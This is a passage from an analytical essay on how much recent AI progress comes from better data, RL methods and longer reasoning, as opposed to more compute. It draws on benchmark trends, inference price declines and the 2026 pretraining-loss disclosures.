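Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, offers a different explanation, mainly for progress since about 2022. Analysts usually measure algorithmic progress as whatever remains after they subtract the contribution of compute, and Millidge thinks most of that remainder comes from better data. His main example compares two open models with nearly identical designs, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later and far better Qwen3. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained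 on huge amounts of mathematics, code, and questions and answers chosen to resemble the tasks that people care about and measure.

He sees RL in much the same way. Companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and example solutions, and they build copies of websites and computer systems where agents can practise. On this view, much of the apparent improvement in RL methods comes from a better supply of practice material.

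The Qwen3 comparison can't separate the possible causes. Qwen3's training set was also much larger, so a model of the same size took more compute to train. Larger models may also have written some of the synthetic text, in which case Qwen3 benefited from the compute used for those models too. Millidge proposed a cleaner experiment: train models with an old and a new recipe, on old and new data, using the same compute.

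Patel and Han ran an experiment of this kind. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest improved scores as much as using 12 times more compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times more.

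Those factors would multiply to 44, but when Patel and Han upgraded both together, the yearly rate they report works out to a total of about 15. The two kinds of improvement nearly add up in test scores, where giving each recipe and each text collection a fixed number of points accounts for 88% of the variation. As in the invented table, effects that look independent in points can look quite different when converted into compute.

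Better data clearly passes the fixed-compute test at this scale. Most of the collections were filtered selections from the same crawl of the web, so the gain didn't come from a larger model either. But it may not hold with more compute. Patel and Han suggest that a small model needs selective data because its capacity is limited, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to be trained on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering became harmful with enough compute. Unlike the Transformer, data filtering would then benefit small laboratories most.

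Millidge's case and the results of Gundlach and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on one fixed collection of web text, where training on more mathematics problems would have little effect, whereas Millidge is explaining test scores, where the effect shows immediately. Patel and Han's runs were also too small to capture much of the benefit of designs that help at scale. Data could therefore be the larger source of progress on tests while a few scale-dependent designs account for most of the progress in loss.

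### Whether efficiency is the right measure for RL

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that all these improvements belong on one scale. He divides them into five groups:

- improvements to the core learning method, which he puts at less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction
- techniques that let models handle much longer texts
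- engineering for particular chips and training set-ups
- better data, including distillation
- changes that "are not really quantifiable" as efficiency, such as RL, the ability to handle images, and tools

Byrnes has never trained a language model and calls the essay quick work outside his expertise, so his classification is more useful than his numbers. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* disputes his low estimate for core methods. It credits Muon, a newer procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, with a factor of about 2 alone, and finds a more than tenfold gain on a test of common sense without distillation or synthetic data. Ordinary web data also improved over those years, so the tenfold gain may not contradict Byrnes.

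A compute estimate can already include a gain from his engineering group, which is the reverse of a disguised compute gain. Suppose a company's chips work at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys many more, they are harder to coordinate, and the figure drops to 40% until its engineers get it back to 60%. The engineers have made training 1.5 times faster, but anyone who counts the new chips at 60% has already included that improvement. Multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice.

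Byrnes is right that RL can't be converted into pretraining compute at a fixed rate. The compute-equivalent gain from RL could be tenfold on a science test, enormous on competition mathematics and undefined for a software task that takes hundreds of turns. A single average would depend mostly on the choice of tests. One of Gundlach's coauthors makes much the same point in a comment on Millidge's essay, saying that many specific changes have led to many specific differences in ability, and that these are hard to count in the same units.

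Yet researchers can separate method from compute even if RL can't be converted into an equivalent amount of pretraining. They can change the RL recipe while holding RL compute fixed, or change the compute while holding the recipe fixed, and compare scores on the task itself, as Khatri and colleagues did for mathematics. Such experiments can't provide a single number for how much RL has improved AI in general.

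### o1's recipe on a small model, and an old recipe on new chips

Suppose OpenAI had applied o1's recipe to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 could handle only about 1,000 tokens at a time, so it had no room for long reasoning. It would also almost never have solved a competition problem. If it succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, and RL used 16 attempts per problem, only about one group of attempts in 6,000 would contain a success to learn from. At that scale, the recipe would have produced almost no gain on such problems.

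A model of the same size with modern training would give a different result. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that RL helped a language model with only 1 billion parameters after pretraining on enough mathematical text. RL can therefore work on models below frontier size, provided they already succeed often enough on the tasks at hand, and better data can provide some of that initial success. Forethought thinks RL on checked answers is likely scale-dependent, since small models level off at much lower performance than large ones, but it finds no conclusive evidence.

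Suppose a developer had 2026's compute but a recipe from 2023: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RL against a model of human preferences, with no RL on checked answers. The developer couldn't use much of the compute for RL, because a model trained for long against an imperfect preference model learns to exploit its errors. Nearly all of the compute would go into pretraining a larger model on more text. The resulting model would have broader knowledge and make fewer errors, but it would not have been trained to reason at length or to work through a task over hundreds of turns.

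The closest real comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, yet GPT-5 was much better at reasoning. Other things also changed between the two models, including the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. But it does suggest that the same compute used in the old way would have improved reasoning much less.

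Real models therefore seem to resemble the invented table. Most of the gain needs both the reasoning recipe and the compute, since the recipe does little without compute and extra compute alone helps but not nearly enough. A laboratory that already has 2026's chips is in the table's right-hand column, where a new recipe can improve its models a great deal without any new hardware. But with only those chips, it can't repeat what OpenAI also did with o1, which was to keep a productive recipe and multiply the compute behind it.

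## How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Unlike their predecessors, reasoning models are trained with RL and write much longer answers. Only the longer answers take extra compute every time the model is used, so it matters how much of the gain comes from them and how much from the RL training.

### Ord's estimate

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the gain that comes from longer reasoning from the rest. He used Epoch AI's scores for two Anthropic models, the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had used as the starting point for 3.7.

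Users can choose how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasons, so its score can be plotted at several output lengths. With output tokens on a logarithmic axis, the points lie close to a straight line. Ord uses this line to estimate what the model would score with the same number of tokens as the older model. He credits RL with the difference between that estimate and the older model's score. The rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

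| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Scores rose by an average of 19 points per tenfold increase in length, so the 6-point gain from RL is about what doubling the length would add.

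Epoch AI had earlier used the same two models to estimate that RL and longer reasoning contributed about equally. It measured the effect of RL by switching off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking. But even then the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, which on Ord's MATH line is worth 6 to 9 points by itself. (Epoch AI also measured the gains in equivalent pretraining compute rather than points, so its shares aren't directly comparable with Ord's.)

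Ord's estimate is based on one pair of models and three tests of mathematics and science. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also benefited from better pretraining, the effect of RL at equal length is even smaller. The straight line is least reliable on Mock AIME, where the older model scored close to zero, but Ord finds that with any reasonable S-curve, the gain from length is still much larger than the gain at equal length.

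A bigger problem is that the charts don't show how the older model would score on MATH if it wrote 30 times as much. If the extra length would have added nothing, RL was worth all 34 points at that length, but if it would have added 20 points, RL was worth only 14. Ord measures RL's contribution first, at the short length, where the model had few tokens to reason with. He acknowledges that RL taught the model to use long chains of reasoning, so the 28 points required both the training and the extra tokens.

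### Whether a model can use more tokens without RL

An experiment on a much smaller model helps fill in the missing point. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, and its average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. The researchers then tried to get the same gain from the original model without further training.

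Extra inference compute did not produce the gain. It was spent on power sampling, which repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favours versions to which the model assigns a higher probability. Power sampling helped on an easier test, but on the 2024 AIME it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 AIME it scored 13.8%, but choosing the most probable token each time scored 13.3% with far less compute.

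The RL-trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per answer, often before checking its work. When the researchers made the original model imitate this by forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its accuracy fell to 4.5%. When they instead inserted the word whenever it was among the model's five most probable next tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

In one experiment, the original model wrote the answers but used the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at only about 4% of tokens, yet it recovered 90.5% of the gain and nearly doubled the length of the answers. Forcing only the opening word to be "Alright", as in the RL-trained model's answers, recovered 35% of the gain.

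In this model, most of the benefit of a longer answer depended on choices that the original model did not make by itself. The experiment only doubled the length, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so it can't show what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have done with 30 times as many. But it suggests that most of the gain Ord credits to length would not have been available without RL.

### Whether RL adds abilities or saves attempts

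Developers can also use more inference compute by having the model attempt a problem many times. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model could solve a problem within 100 attempts before RL, RL may only have made the right answer more likely on the first attempt.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started this debate by comparing open models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts without RL than with it.

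Lucky guesses could produce such a result in mathematics, because a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that RL makes good reasoning more likely but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning, while distillation can add new kinds from the teacher.

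This may be because RL learns nothing from a problem on which every rollout fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems on which the model most needs new methods. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL but right after it. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

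Results from 2026 on a wider range of tasks are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues had their 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each problem 1,024 times before RL and 1,024 times after. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt, then with 1,024.

| Test | Before RL | After RL on mathematics | After RL on mathematics and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 / 97.8 | 87.1 / 96.6 | 88.1 / 95.8 |
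| AIME 2024 | 15.7 / 90.0 | 33.5 / 83.3 | 44.4 / 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 / 76.7 | 24.0 / 83.3 | 31.2 / 90.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 / 63.1 | 25.8 / 63.7 | 31.6 / 60.5 |
| BoxNet (a reasoning task the model rarely solves) | 3.8 / 34.0 | 9.9 / 51.0 | 11.2 / 67.0 |

RL raised the first-attempt success rate on every test in the table. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it increased the number of problems solved on some tests and reduced it on others. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop there amounts to one or two problems. The increase on BoxNet is much larger. A Gemma model also solved more BoxNet problems in 1,024 attempts after RL, rising from 16% to 30%, even though its first-attempt success rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3%.

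Even if a model solves more problems in 1,024 attempts after RL, it may not have gained new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it in 1,024. If RL raises the rate to once in 500, the chance rises to 87%, although the model could already produce the solution. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can improve or worsen the result, depending on whether RL strengthens or suppresses the rare strategies that hard problems need.

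They also had a language model classify the approach used in each answer to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question from before RL and 16 from after. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the later answers used an approach that none of the 16 earlier ones had. On one coding question, all 16 earlier programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 later ones used a faster search. However, 16 answers are too few to show that an approach is new, because one that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

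The loss of variety may be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues found that, with 256 attempts on the AIME problems, their original model solved 61.6% and their RL-trained model solved 61.4%. The hybrid, which took 4% of its tokens from the RL-trained model, solved 67.5%. Its lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the original model falls just short of significance. The hybrid has to run both models at every token, so it is useful for studying RL but is not a practical way to save compute.

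For most users, the first attempt matters more than the 256th. Making 256 attempts with the original 4-billion-parameter model would use about 830,000 tokens per problem and require a way to recognize the right answer. A test suite can do that for code, but new mathematics problems usually have no such check.

RL saves inference compute when the number of attempts is small. In the same run, the RL-trained model succeeded 19.8% of the time with one attempt, close to the original model's 20.8% with four. Four of the original model's answers take about 13,000 tokens, while one answer from the RL-trained model takes 6,500. In this case RL halved the tokens needed for a given success rate, even though it doubled the length of each answer. Before RL on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' larger model also needed about four attempts on the 2024 AIME to match its success rate with one attempt afterward.

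RL may improve a model's results over many attempts less than its results in a single attempt. In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, RL kept raising the larger models' single-attempt scores but hardly changed their 16-attempt scores. More pretraining often raised the 16-attempt scores more than RL did with the same compute.

### Longer answers and larger tasks

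A model may also use more tokens because it is doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to treating every rise in token use as a loss of cost-effectiveness. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. If one model does an hour's work for $5 and its successor does eight hours' work for $40, the cost rises eightfold but stays at 5% of what the person would charge. Redwood Research would attribute a gain to inference scaling only if the cost rose relative to the human cost of the same task. It suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such a rise, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data.

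The objection is weaker against Ord's comparison than it is for agents that take on longer projects. In Ord's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 30 times as many tokens on the same mathematics problems, so its cost relative to a person's rose.

### The falling price of a fixed score

Ord's estimate also applies to only one point in time. In the reply that questioned his 10,000-fold figure, Epoch AI argued that inference costs may be less persistent than he suggests, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but each token cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell by a factor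 of about 3. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's overall estimate of five- to tenfold.

Most of the causes that Epoch AI lists are software:

- Models learn to reason more concisely, as Anthropic's did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.
- Distillation produces capable smaller models, which use less compute per token.
- Better serving methods, such as speculative decoding and more efficient use of memory, let the same chips produce more tokens.

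Newer chips, which provide more FLOP per dollar, account for the rest. Epoch AI does not measure how much each cause contributes, and it warns that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate software from hardware in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price per token, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Anyone can host a model with public weights, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. If prices fell faster across all models than among these open ones, that is a rough sign that profit margins shrank.

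| Yearly fall in price for a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Open models only | 4.6 times | 4.7 times |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Part left for software | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |

The software factor depends much more on which models the analysis includes than on the hardware estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would barely change the software factor, leaving it at 3.1 on both tests. If the sample includes every open model, rather than only those that improved on earlier ones, the factor falls to 1.9 on Mock AIME and the price of a given GPQA score shows no clear fall. Even for the narrower sample, the 90% interval on GPQA runs from 1.5 to 6.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October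 2026) still uses 3.2 as its estimate for open models.

Some other estimates are much higher. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) fits a trend, going back to 2023, to the cost of reaching fixed scores on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Halving every two months would be a 64-fold fall each year. The cost per task of matching the original GPT-4's score fell from about $0.60 to $0.0014. Part of the difference between estimates may come from the earlier starting date, when models were new and prices had further to fall. The score level also matters. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

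### How long the extra tokens stay expensive

Fixing answer length at the older model's level would remove 63% to 92% of the gain that Ord measured. By that measure, most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from inference compute. But RL made the extra tokens useful, and later software made them cheaper, so inference compute accounts for a much smaller share of the gain over a longer period. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running a test constant, progress over time slowed by 48% on GPQA Diamond, 19% on a test of software bugs and 15% on Mock AIME. Ord's shares were 63% for GPQA Diamond and 92% for Mock AIME.

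The contrast is greatest on Mock AIME because the price of reaching a given score fell so fast. Ord compares a model with its immediate predecessor, while the price data covers a year and a half in which cheaper models caught up with expensive ones. At one point, $0.10 bought about the same Mock AIME score as $1.00 had three months earlier.

A 30-fold increase in tokens can therefore become affordable fairly soon. If the price of reaching a fixed score falls tenfold a year, it drops to a thirtieth in about a year and a half, and if it falls fivefold a year, that takes just over two years. Users who always want the best model won't see their bills fall this way, because the savings go toward having each new model do more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

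With a fixed stock of chips, only software improvements could lower the price. At threefold a year, a 30-fold reduction would take about three years. It may take longer, because the threefold rate includes distillation, and some of the savings come from training small models for longer than would otherwise be worthwhile. A laboratory that couldn't buy more chips would have to take the extra training compute from its other training runs and experiments.

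## What the record of 2024 to 2026 says about compute and methods

Between 2024 and 2026, developers changed their methods and their compute at the same time. Nobody can rerun those years with only one of them changing, but the record still narrows the possible explanations. It includes capability scores for well over a hundred models, compute estimates for some of them, and the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026.

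### The faster trend since 2024

A single test is a poor guide to progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, using a curve of this kind:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

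Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a sets how sharply success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty succeeds half the time. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154.

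Epoch AI took the 17 models, out of 149, that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. In the best fit, the record rises by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Two lines fitted better than one in about 90% of resampled data sets, but Epoch AI didn't test them against a curve that steepens gradually.

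METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress with a different measure, the time horizon. This is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI finds that progress on this measure also sped up, by about 40% from October 2024.

The breakpoint in the ECI comes too early for reasoning models to be the whole explanation. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, five months after the best estimate and a few weeks after the end of its 90% interval. The form of the fit may account for some of the mismatch. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores as well as a trend two to three times as steep. Two lines that have to meet can't jump, so the fit may start the steeper line early to compensate. Some of the gain probably did come first, though. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did not reason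 at length before answering, scored 5 points more in May 2024 than GPT-4 Turbo had in April. (The margins of error on both scores are larger than that.)

Epoch AI calculates that after September 2024 the record rose by 14 points a year with reasoning models, while models without long reasoning gained 6 points a year, slightly less than the earlier trend. The cause of the acceleration was therefore mostly specific to reasoning models.

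In Epoch AI's later analysis, progress accelerated on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, but followed a single straight line on the fourth measure, which is based on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and developers have not focused their RL on tasks of that kind. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. This pattern would be expected if RL caused the acceleration, but it does not show whether the gains came from better RL methods or more RL compute. The WeirdML evidence is also weak, because its scores cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

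### Yearly rates of software progress

Researchers try to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute by estimating how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. These estimates of software progress differ widely, partly because they cover different parts of training.

The lowest rate, a factor of 1.6 a year, comes from Patel and Han's small pretraining runs, which showed a total gain of about 15 times over six years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used the loss of published models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, used benchmark scores and found a gain of about sixfold a year. The tenfold figure in the Epoch AI primer is Anson Ho's best guess for all software, including post-training.

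| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Data and recipes in small pretraining runs | 1.6 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining loss | about 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores | about 6 times |
| Epoch AI primer | A guess for all software | about 10 times (2 to 50) |

The rates rise as the estimates include more of post-training. Post-training methods may have improved very quickly, or analysts may have mistaken unrecorded compute for better methods. For example, if methods improve threefold in a year when RL compute grows from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute, an analyst who counts only pretraining compute could report a sixfold improvement in software.

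Epoch AI's entry for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how little outsiders know about RL compute. Moonshot had trained the underlying model, Kimi K2, with about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI assumed that the additional post-training used between 1% and 100% of that amount, which puts the total between 3.0 and 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it records a middle value of 4.2 × 10²⁴. K2 Thinking scored about 5 ECI points more than K2, a gain that might have taken almost no extra compute or as much as pretraining did.

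Estimates based on pretraining loss avoid this problem only by leaving out post-training. Most yearly rates also assume that improvements help equally at every scale, but some of the most important improvements don't. The measured rate also depends on the starting model. If the first model to reach some score had weak methods and a huge amount of compute, later models will match it with far less compute, and the rate will be high even if the best methods have hardly improved.

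### Models with the same pretraining loss

Late in 2026, two developers published data that helps separate pretraining from later stages. Pachocki released the losses of OpenAI's models on 22 November, and Kaplan responded on 4 December with a loss curve for Anthropic's. They were discussing whether laboratories should use loss to pace the development of AI. Under Pachocki's proposal, each laboratory would commit not to train models below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This would slow progress only to the extent that models with the same loss have similar capabilities, and reasoning models show that capabilities can differ at the same loss.

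Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability index scores of 127 and 149. One would expect equal losses if OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model, as SemiAnalysis reported. The index has changed slightly over time, and Epoch AI's December 2025 table shows a smaller gap, with GPT-4o at 128, o1 at 142 and o3 at 147. In either version, OpenAI gained around 20 points in eleven months without a better pretrained model.

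How typical is this pair? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked at 19 open-weight reasoning models that came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the underlying pretrained model on text from after its training data ended, adjusting for differences in how models divide text into tokens. A regression then predicted a model's ECI score from this loss and the model's release date:

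ECI = constant + k × loss + 6.9 × years

The coefficient k is the change in score for each unit of loss. The last term means that, at the same loss, models released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The record for open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the period. The yearly gain at the same loss is 52% of that rise, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

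The two rates describe slightly different things, because the regression uses all 19 models and the record depends only on the best ones. With so few models, a few unusual ones could also change the results a lot. When Ivanov included only models from a single laboratory, the result changed more than in milder checks, though 52% stayed within the error bars. Results were similar whether the text was web pages, code or a mixture of other material.

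A more important limit is that models with the same loss may have used different amounts of compute. The 6.9 points a year could come from better post-training methods, but also from larger RL runs, longer answers, or training on the outputs of stronger models. The remaining 48% doesn't measure the contribution of compute either, because a developer can lower pretraining loss with better data or a better recipe. Ivanov's regression divides progress between two stages of training, and both method and compute contribute to each stage.

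The rate also depends on the period. Scores rose 18 to 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, or 20 to 24 points a year, about three times Ivanov's rate. The most likely reason is that large-scale RL and long reasoning were introduced between those two models, whereas every model in Ivanov's regression already had both. Open-weight developers could also learn from o1 and DeepSeek's published recipe, so their progress may differ from that of the leading companies. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to models with private weights.

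### Total training compute

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that total training compute often did not rise steeply along with capability. It should have if unrecorded RL compute explained most of the recent gains simply by making training runs much bigger.

| Model | Release | Estimated training FLOP | ECI | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | 5 |
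| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 142 | 56 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | 110 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | 137 |

GPT-5 took about three times as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored 24 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with about a quarter more compute. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b beat the original GPT-4 by 14 points with less than a quarter of its compute. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored slightly lower.

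The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and for gpt-oss-120b it assumed that post-training added 10%. But the differences between models are large enough that errors of a factor of two or three would not change the overall pattern. The table leaves out GPT-4o because Epoch AI inferred its compute partly from its benchmark scores, so that estimate can't be used to judge how much compute contributed to those scores.

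In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That total reportedly includes RL. Kaplan added that outside estimates have typically been too high. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, these models used at most 3.7 times as much. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated for training compute in general, Anthropic would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by about June 2025.

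Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. The evidence supports this for total training compute, but it doesn't show that RL compute stayed small, because RL compute can grow enormously while the total stays low. Suppose Anthropic pretrained two models with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and used 4 × 10²³ FLOP of RL on the first and 4 × 10²⁵ on the second. RL compute would have grown a hundredfold, yet the second model's total would be 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still under the limit. On the slopes in OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raises the score on a hard mathematics test by over 30 points.

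Such a gain would count as progress in method if compute means total training FLOP, and mostly as a gain from compute if it means RL FLOP. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could make this kind of gain once, while RL is still small enough to grow a hundredfold without taking chips from other work. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another hundredfold increase in RL would make the whole training run about 50 times larger.

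Training totals also leave out the compute used for inference, teacher models and experiments, of which experiments may use the most. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. That is consistent with modest training runs if finding a good recipe takes many more FLOP than using it.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

At OpenAI, almost all the improvement between early 2023 and late 2025 came from outside pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose lower loss Mowshowitz attributes to its size. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

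Pachocki's post gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). More recent models have losses below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

The sevenfold acceleration reported by Cotra and Denain is that large only because their earlier average includes a long plateau. They fit a single slope of 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, but in these values nearly all of the decline in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the loss fell by 0.08 in a year or less. The plateau followed. The rate since February 2026, 0.156 a year, is about twice the rate between those two models.

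Part of the plateau may come from how OpenAI measured loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary, which can divide the same text into fewer tokens. This raises the average loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, if a text has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss is 0.91, its total loss is 910. If the new tokenizer divides that text into 900 tokens, the same total gives an average of 1.01. That increase is larger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the switch, in which case GPT-4o and its successors predicted text better than the chart suggests.

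Ord has suggested that the shape of the chart could be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, and newer models train on more code, so they could improve on this test faster than on text in general. Patel and Han avoided comparing models by loss because a model's loss on any fixed text depends partly on how closely its training data resembles that text. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. However, Ivanov found that open-weight models rank similarly by loss on code and by loss on web pages. Mowshowitz doubts that the fall is an artefact but does not rule it out.

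If the fall is real, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that it could come from a backlog at OpenAI, without pretraining methods having suddenly begun to improve seven times faster. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while accumulating research results and chips that it couldn't fully use in a larger pretraining run. Around March 2026 it finished a model known internally as Spud, which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then train progressively larger models in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough time for a larger run, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months.

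On this account, the drop in loss needed both better methods and more compute. The methods removed the obstacle, and compute that OpenAI already had produced much of the gain. A company without spare chips could have made the same discoveries and seen a smaller drop. If so, the steep slope is also temporary, because a company can catch up on two years of delayed progress only once. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks a similar avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

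### Why Anthropic sped up

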